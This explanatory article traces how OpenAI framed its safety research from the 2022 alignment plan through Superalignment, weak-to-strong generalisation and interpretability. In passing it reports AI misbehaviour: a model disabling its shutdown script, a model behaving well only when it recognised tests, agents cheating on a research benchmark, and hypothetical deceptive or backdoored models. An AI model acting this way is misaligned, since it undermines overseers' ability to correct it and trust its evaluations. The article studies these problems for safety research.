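# How OpenAI's framing of safety research changed, from the 2022 alignment approach to preparedness categories and back towards alignment

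## Two ways to choose safety research, and how to tell which one a company follows

OpenAI is a company in San Francisco that builds large AI models, sells access to them and studies how they behave. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental work, benefits all humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the for-profit corporation that does the work. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Information reported that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, had close to a billion weekly users in July 2026.

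Since 2022, OpenAI has described the purpose of its safety research in several ways. At times it has written mainly about keeping very capable AI under human direction, and at other times about stopping people from using AI to make weapons or break into computers. The research itself may or may not have changed along with these descriptions. To find out, we need to define some terms, explain how people choose which safety problems to work on, and decide what evidence would count.

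### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is a person using an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is an AI system acting against the instructions, intentions or values its makers meant it to follow. Alignment is the work of making a system try to do what people intend and value, including when nobody is checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who gets the model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment it is the AI, which might give a confident answer that passes human checks even though it has learned enough to know the answer is wrong.

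The two problems have different remedies. A developer can counter a bad user by restricting access, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. With a misaligned model, the developer first tries to train it better, then limits its permissions and monitors it closely, as a security department would with an untrusted insider. Because monitoring is used for both problems, a company can describe the same monitoring project as work on either one.

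OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse and misalignment more broadly. Misuse covers any application of AI that violates laws and democratic values, from phishing to censorship, and misalignment covers any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, including well-meant actions with bad side effects. Shah and colleagues would class many of those side effects as "mistakes", because the system did not know that harm would follow. Under the wider definition, a company can count more of its ordinary product work as alignment research, which affects any attempt to measure how much of that research it does. Some cases are both misuse and misalignment under any definition, such as a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights.

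### Four terms from the research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences. Its weakness is that people reward what looks right to them. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), written while Ngo worked at OpenAI, cites a program that learned to hold a claw between the camera and a ball, so human raters thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it.

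An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, a developer can measure hacking skill with a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model must get past a practice system's defences to find hidden information.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, investigated why Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and saw that it could not both finish its assigned maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

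Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge alone. For example, an AI can write a critique that helps a human reviewer notice a flaw in another model's answer. OpenAI lists this among its own results.

### Working backward from a threat

One way to choose research is to start with a harm and ask what would have to happen for it to occur. For misuse, Shah and colleagues begin with a threat model, a realistic description of who might cause severe harm, what they would need from an AI system and what they would do with it. They use this description to derive tasks that serve as proxies for the dangerous skill, build an evaluation from those tasks, and set a score above which they treat the danger as real.

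If a model scores below the line, the developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If it scores above the line, the developer needs safeguards, which a separate team then attacks. This team gets advantages that an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the far greater effort a real adversary might put in. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step, such as release.

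This approach also suits research on misalignment. Nanda and colleagues sketch a project that starts from the wish to catch a "scheming" AI, one that secretly works against its developers. They narrow this to the aim of identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems, and then to an experiment that is possible now, which is to train a model to have a secret goal and see whether researchers who do not know the goal can extract it. A company that moves from studying biological weapons to studying misaligned models may therefore have added a threat to its list without changing how it chooses research.

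The best reason to work backward is that some harms are too severe to wait for. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers risk useless rules if they act before strong evidence exists and serious harm if they wait. Shah and colleagues see the same problem for researchers, who have to start work on safeguards before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities behind the risk. Ngo argues that evidence about AGI is hard to get before someone builds it, so people must reason about it in advance, with considerable uncertainty. A threat list also lets people decide beforehand what score should make them act.

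When research planned around scenarios fails, it is usually because the harm comes from something the scenarios didn't cover. Shah and colleagues state that their risk areas are not exhaustive, and they leave goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. Scenarios also seem more credible as they gain detail, although every added detail makes them less likely.

An unlisted problem can even invalidate the test for a listed one. In 2025 Anthropic, a rival developer, ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded a misalignment rate of zero. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate was roughly 8%. Anthropic had listed the threat and had tests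 for it, but the first score was wrong because the tests did not measure whether the model recognised them.

### Working forward from today's models

The alternative is to start from something researchers can study now and follow it towards larger problems. Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, exploring it freely for a fixed period (they aim for two weeks), and then testing any findings objectively.

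In one project they supervised, two researchers compared a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought, with the simpler base model. The models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, notably ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was poor at telling when to. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers didn't need a catastrophe scenario to begin this work, but for the same reason the result doesn't show how much safer anyone has become.

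The main advantage here is feedback. Nanda and colleagues learned its value after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They had measured progress largely by how faithfully the parts reproduced the original activity, but could not tell how useful a better score was. They learned far more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that detectors built on the technique would be more reliable on unfamiliar data, and this proved mostly false.

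OpenAI says it follows this approach, taking incremental steps and measuring continuously "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states".

The choice then depends on whether lessons from one generation of models carry over to the next. Shah and colleagues assume that they mostly will, because they expect no large jumps in general ability so long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, but they don't expect it to skip the stages at which a flawed method would show its flaws. Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, instead predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities suddenly generalise widely while its alignment does not, so that many safety properties established earlier break. If he is right, good results on today's models are weak evidence about the systems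 that matter most. OpenAI's view is closer to that of Shah and colleagues, since it now regards AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, though it also warns that insights from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

A second worry concerns the people who choose the research. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In his example of two newcomers, Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for other work, while Bob takes on an easier one, produces something tangible, and keeps his motivation and funding. If this happens across a field, most of it ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they lead to the hard ones. Wentworth also argues that a lab's chief executive who wants to win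 the race to AGI will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety is most compatible with racing.

Wentworth assumes that most researchers behave like Bob, but he concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. His argument is best read as a warning about incentives. It applies fairly strongly to a company that sells the models it studies, because the problems easiest to study there are often the ones its customers complain about.

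In the online discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter complained that much of the field no longer even aspires to solve misalignment. Someone defended small steps by replying that the vast majority of progress in the world is marginal. The same critic also made an argument that applies to working backward, which is that a rule requiring every project to start from a known use would have excluded Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for.

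Few organisations follow only one method. OpenAI writes that its evaluations are "often guided by a threat model" in the same document where it rejects working backward. The two statements are compatible, since a team can pick its target from a list of threats and then proceed by small experiments. But they mean that a company's description of its method is poor evidence of which method it follows.

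### What would show that the research changed

A new framing can change what research a company does, or only what the company calls it. If the framing changed the research, there should be shifts after the announcement that were not already underway, and some older line of work should have lost resources. Five kinds of evidence can help show whether this happened, though some are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

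Compute, the chips and running time that experiments use, is probably the best evidence of which way a company follows, because compute given to safety researchers cannot also train or run a product. It is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to get, since they generally learn of a figure only when a company chooses to publish one. OpenAI writes that it is exploring ways to improve alignment directly by using compute, but doesn't say how much. A promised share of compute is weaker evidence than a report of what the researchers received.

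Staff numbers are nearly as hard to get. Author lists, job advertisements and public resignations give only a partial picture of who works on what, and they don't show how people divide their time, so outside estimates are imprecise. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, estimates that between 30 and 60 full-time workers follow the pragmatic interpretability agenda that Nanda and colleagues advocate. The range is this wide even though the agenda's followers publish openly.

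Grants are easier to follow, because funders like to announce them and recipients can confirm them. But funding outside researchers may not change the work inside the company, and the announced sum often covers much besides safety. Bengio and colleagues record a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes "including" technical solutions to AI resilience, so it is unclear how much will go to those solutions. A pledge also doesn't show that the money has been paid.

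Publications are the most detailed public record of what a company's researchers tried and found. However, the company decides what to release, so a gap may mean that it withheld work or that it did none. Papers also lag behind changes in strategy, and one that appears a month after a change almost certainly began before it. The useful comparison is between the methods and problems in successive papers, whatever programme name they carry.

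Internal rules count when they oblige a particular person or group to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Somebody therefore has to develop and test those safeguards. An internal advisory group recommends them, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders cannot routinely watch the leaders apply this published rule.

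Legal requirements have made this slightly more transparent. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Practices that go beyond the law stay in the company's own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in that policy.

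### The framings in order

- From 2019: iterative deployment, the theory that releasing successive systems step by step teaches a company how to make the next one safer. It runs alongside all the later framings.
- 2022: alignment as the problem of building a training signal for very capable AI.
- July 2023 to May 2024: Superalignment, a programme to align AI much smarter than people within four years.
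- October 2023 to April 2025: preparedness for named dangers. OpenAI (2023) announced work on the framework on 26 October 2023. In the first version, that December, OpenAI called it "just one piece" of its approach to safety and alignment, and a revision followed in April 2025.
- 2024 to 2026: research on how models already in use, or close to release, behave with users and attackers.
- 2025 to mid-2026: a return to publishing research on misaligned models.
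- July to December 2026: alignment as a condition of further training. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, the company wrote that recent events, including an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had added urgency to its monitoring, alignment and containment work at every stage of training. In September OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

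## The 2022 plan: a training signal for very capable AI

On 24 August 2022, three OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, published a short plan called *Our approach to alignment research*. They wrote that their work focused on "engineering a scalable training signal for very smart AI systems". A training signal is the information a model uses to learn which of its outputs are better. In a video game, the score can serve as this signal. For many useful tasks a person has to supply it, and people get worse at this as the tasks become harder to judge.

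The plan had three "pillars": training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models' work, and eventually training models to do alignment research. The first two came from an older programme. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written while Leike was at DeepMind, had proposed that an AI system should learn from its user what to aim for, then learn to achieve it by reinforcement learning.

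### Training with human feedback

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was then selling, had learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to follow users' instructions. Leike told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, that if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

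OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, many of which came from customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.
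3. The model practised on 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The team subtracted a penalty for drifting far from the model of step 1, because a model that pursues an imperfect score too hard finds answers that score well without being good.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3, so Leike, Schulman and Wu could say that it used less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. They also said it took about 20,000 hours of human feedback. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers.

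The hundredfold figure is based on which answers people preferred on the kinds of prompts customers sent, so it doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it was supposed to use only a supplied text (21% against 41%). But it could still accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told contractors to reward humility, and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

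This research worked forward from existing models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the drawback that it doesn't directly address problems that appear only with superhuman systems. Leike, Schulman and Wu agreed. They didn't expect RLHF to be enough for AGI, since most of what customers asked for was easy for people to check.

### Helping people judge harder work

Because RLHF rewards what looks right to people, the three researchers expected it to fail on work that people can't check well, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase. Their main solution was recursive reward modelling. People first train a model on a task they can judge unaided. That model then helps them judge a harder task, so they can train a model on that task too, and so on.

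Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had already tried this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), using books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A person would normally have to read a novel to judge a summary of it. To avoid this, the team cut each book into sections and trained a model to summarise those, with contractors comparing its attempts. They then joined several of these summaries together, trained the model to summarise the result, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. Contractors checked these summaries of summaries only against the shorter texts they were made from. Each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if contractors had read the whole book first.

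The team tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020. Contractors who had read the books gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7. Some human summaries also received that score, but the model's average was well below the human one, partly because mistakes in summaries of short passages carried over into the higher-level summaries built from them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A contractor checking the next level up could not have noticed the mistake, because it was already in the text they were checking against.

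In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a more general kind of help. They trained a model to criticise short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For instance, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a good criticism was that the story was set in the video game Minecraft. Contractors looked for as many flaws as they could, and found about 50% more when they could see up to eight of the model's criticisms than when they worked alone.

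Contractors who had the model's help might simply have been accepting bad criticisms. To check this, the team had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it, and the share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid barely changed (71% against 73%). The help therefore did improve their checking, though most of the extra flaws they found were minor and people could do the task unaided. The experiment is good evidence that a model can make human checkers more thorough, but it left untested whether a model can help them judge work beyond their own ability, which recursive reward modelling requires.

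### Handing the research over to AI

Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed the smaller goal of building a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and letting it work on the rest of the problem. Such a system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and it wouldn't need unrestricted internet access. They conceded that their existing models weren't capable enough for this, and reported no experiments on the proposal. The Superalignment team took up their goal in 2023.

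Under this plan, human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the AI's research instead of doing their own. That saves labour only if, as the three wrote, "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". Otherwise the reviewers would either delay the work or approve flawed research, which would then shape the next generation of models.

That December, Leike defended the claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He pointed out that sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also noted that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which implies that many problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find.

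The last example is weaker than it looks. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are quick to check, so the conjecture is not evidence about whether alignment research resembles them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. A reviewer can partly get around this by rejecting any program that is hard to follow and asking for a clearer one. This works well if clear versions exist and the programmer isn't hiding anything.

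Leike's most relevant comparison was with peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, however, so two committees choosing that share at random would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right.

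Leike was open about where the principle might fail. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. Reviewers also couldn't safely run code they suspected was malicious, and he wrote that it might then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw. The principle therefore seems fairly safe for honest work that people can test, but doubtful when a system is trying to deceive them. Leike replied to doubters that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers are in trouble too, because nobody who solved the problem could convince anyone else. That is a fair point, but researchers reviewing a colleague's paper don't usually have to assume that the author is working against them.

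A model may also have information that it can't or doesn't give its reviewers. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at describing the flaw, and that this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small, and his team had since looked for a clearer case without success. Still, it worried him that larger models did no better. He proposed rejecting any work the model couldn't support with evidence, even if this meant losing some good results.

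### Objections and replies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, responded in December 2022. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, MIRI employee Rob Bensinger passed on the views of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They praised OpenAI for publishing a plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. But they disagreed with the plan, which they described as a version of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Readers were asked to write their own critiques before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs.

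One reader's critique concerned inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to actually pursue the goal it was trained on. Training selects models by how they behave. A sufficiently intelligent model that knows it is in training will behave well in order to be released, whether or not it shares its trainers' goals. Good behaviour would then be about equally likely from an aligned model and a misaligned one, so the trainers couldn't use it to tell them apart. A better training signal wouldn't fix this, since it too would only reward behaviour.

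Leike replied that he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this problem emerging in language models. He proposed to keep evaluating models after release and to retrain them whenever they behaved badly in a new situation. This would help with a model whose faults are visible, but much less with the one the reader described, which behaves well as long as it expects someone to be checking.

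Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to the aim itself. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he criticised a common strategy of writing down what people want almost perfectly as a training objective and then getting the AI to care only about that objective. He argued that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Leike, Schulman and Wu had already accepted that the hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with the training signal, but they maintained that a good signal would still be necessary.

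Another of MIRI's respondents argued that an AI able to help with alignment research could also help make AI more capable. The plan would work only if the AI helped alignment more than it helped capabilities, if OpenAI could restrict its use, or if there was enough time regardless, and the respondent doubted all three. The respondent also complained that the plan rested on assumptions about how AI would develop but included no predictions that could prove them false, and no procedure for changing course if they were.

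Leike largely accepted the first of these points. He wrote that most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning: writing code, training models and looking at plots. But he expected other people to automate machine learning research as soon as they could, whatever OpenAI did. He also thought automation would help safety researchers, because they could ask for more compute when their methods were falling behind, which is easier than asking colleagues to stop work they are excited about. His prediction about other people is plausible, but it only shows that OpenAI's restraint might achieve little. The benefit to safety researchers depends on OpenAI granting their request, and the August plan made no commitment about compute.

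### What OpenAI was already paying for

The plan mostly described work the alignment team had already done. The book paper came out in September 2021, the InstructGPT paper in March 2022 and the critique paper in June 2022, and Leike, Wu and Long Ouyang co-wrote all three. For new work, the researchers promised a set of coding tasks that people would find hard to judge without help. They gave no budget or team size. The clearest spending is on InstructGPT, which was both alignment research and an improvement to the company's only commercial product. It is therefore hard to say how much of that money OpenAI would have spent without concern for safety.

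Leike, Schulman and Wu also called robustness and interpretability "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in". Robustness research studies how models perform on unusual or hostile inputs, and interpretability studies what happens inside them. This was a serious gap, because if researchers can't infer a model's goals from its behaviour, they need some way to look inside it. Leike hoped that better interpretability tools would uncover information that models hold but leave out of their answers. In August 2022 OpenAI was still advertising for people to do this work.

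## Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024: the programme and its results

The 2022 plan had no deadline or budget. OpenAI set both on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a team they would lead together. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike and Sutskever thought such AI could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and they wrote that OpenAI had no way to steer or control it.

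OpenAI chose superintelligence rather than AGI as the target because it was unsure how quickly AI would develop and wanted to prepare for the harder case. To succeed, the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", to be used over the four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total supply later grew tenfold, the same compute would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence, so the Superalignment team had no exclusive claim to the compute. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, misread the promise when it wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

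The new team included researchers from the previous alignment team and from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI presented the team as an addition to its work on ChatGPT's safety and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. In the announcement, OpenAI set a new priority but did not say what, if anything, would lose resources.

### Three steps towards an automated researcher

The central idea was still the one from 2022, an AI system that could take over alignment research. Leike and Sutskever proposed three steps for making the first such system trustworthy:

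1. Develop a training method that works even when people can't judge the model's answers. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight). The team would also study generalisation, which here means how a model trained on tasks people can check will behave on tasks they can't.
2. Validate the trained model. A model can do well in training and still have faults nobody has noticed, so the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
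3. Stress-test the whole process. If the checks find nothing, they may simply be poor checks. The team would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

The second step covered robustness and interpretability, the two areas in which the 2022 plan had admitted underinvestment.

Leike explained what the automated researcher would do in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He expected the wider field to automate the ordinary engineering, such as running experiments, while his team concentrated on automating the decisions about which experiments would help alignment. He wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks, because people who do only one task in a hundred can get through a hundred times as much research.

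Filan objected that a system able to do all this would have to be creative, good at planning and expert in misalignment, which might already make it dangerous. If so, OpenAI would need to solve much of the alignment problem before it could safely use the system. Leike replied that this was an empirical question. Researchers could measure a model's dangerous skills, such as the ability to copy its own weights out of the company, and compare them with its usefulness for research. They could also give the model small, separate tasks that didn't require long-term goals.

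Filan doubted that anyone could choose the next experiment without the larger aim in mind. Leike agreed, but suggested putting the aim in the prompt and having people judge each proposal straight away. This would avoid training a model to pursue a goal over several years. However, it relies on people recognising a good research direction, and the programme started from the worry that people would become unable to judge the AI's work.

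### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023 nobody could test people supervising an AI much smarter than themselves, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the person and a large model in place of the superhuman AI.

The team first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the team trained the large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They hoped the student would outperform its supervisor because it had already learned a lot about the task in pretraining and would need the labels only to learn which task people wanted done.

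They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, which identified 56.6% of images correctly. The student, a stronger model, reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, for a PGR of about 0.42.

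The main experiments used language models built like GPT-4, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language benchmarks, in subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25% of the gap. It rose to nearly 80% when the team added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels.

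In chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best move, PGR could exceed 40% if the two models were close in size. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the students got larger. Training in stages improved the results: the supervisor trained a somewhat larger model, which then labelled examples for a still larger one. Leike and Sutskever hoped to align successive generations of AI in much the same way. However, early tests of training in stages gave only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on the third task.

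That task was reward modelling, in which the student predicted which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This result matters most for OpenAI's existing methods, because RLHF depends on a reward model. Further training on the conversations, without the human preferences, raised this share by 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research, and they described their improvements as proofs of concept.

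"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also describes two ways in which its experiments might be too easy. First, GPT-4's pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions, whereas nobody can write down superhuman knowledge for a model to read. The image experiment partly addresses this, since that student had seen no image labels in pretraining. Second, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it might learn to repeat their mistakes. The students in these experiments were fairly bad at imitating their supervisors.

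To test how much this mattered, the team added the supervisor's answer to the end of each question, so that the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence term it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. This was an extreme case, but it suggests that the good results depended on the students being poor at imitating the supervisor, and future models may be better at it. Burns and colleagues also assumed that pretrained models would not already be deceptive, and none of their experiments involved a student that was hiding what it knew.

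*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later explained part of this mathematically. It derived upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traced its main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warned against training for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already seen this problem when the gap between the models was large. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors.

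In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same problem to test automated research in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another of the 2023 authors, took part. The team had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR on a set of chat preferences. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

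The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), but it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They had chosen this research problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

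A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), came closer to practical alignment work. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 trained models to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), working on one failure at a time. Guidance from experienced human researchers did not improve the agents' results. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored nearly as well on the ten failures as the released model. Part of what Leike and Sutskever wanted therefore existed before their mid-2027 deadline, though at another company and only for failures researchers already knew how to measure.

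### Looking inside the models

The Superalignment team's first interpretability result came from work published in May 2023, two months before the team was announced. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. A neuron is a small unit inside a model whose activity rises or falls as the model processes text. The researchers gave GPT-4 some text along with a neuron's activity on each word, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The researchers scored each explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activity.

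OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and the method worked less well on larger models. However, nobody had to inspect each neuron, and scores rose when the team used a more capable model to write the explanations. OpenAI presented the project as a start on automating alignment research.

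An explanation could score well and still be wrong. One neuron responded to the ends of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responded to every "stop" scored well because it covered every case in which the neuron was active, even though it also covered many in which it wasn't. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), other researchers tested whether each neuron responded to all and only the text its explanation described, and whether it affected how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. This was a serious problem for anyone hoping to detect deception this way, since a monitor watching a mislabelled neuron would miss it.

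Part of the difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore looked for patterns across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that has to describe the model's internal activity using only a few items from a very large vocabulary of "latents". If x is the list of numbers that records GPT-4's activity at one point in a text, the autoencoder computes

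z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Vz + b

The autoencoder learns the numbers in W, V and b during training. W(x − b) gives every latent a value, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder builds x̂, its reconstruction of x, from those k latents. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Because the autoencoder can use so few latents at once, each one should come to stand for something specific, such as phrases about people being flawed.

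Earlier designs used a penalty to discourage large numbers of active latents, but it also shrank the values of the useful ones. Setting k directly avoids this shrinkage. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a large autoencoder could also stop responding to any input. Gao and colleagues kept the figure to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

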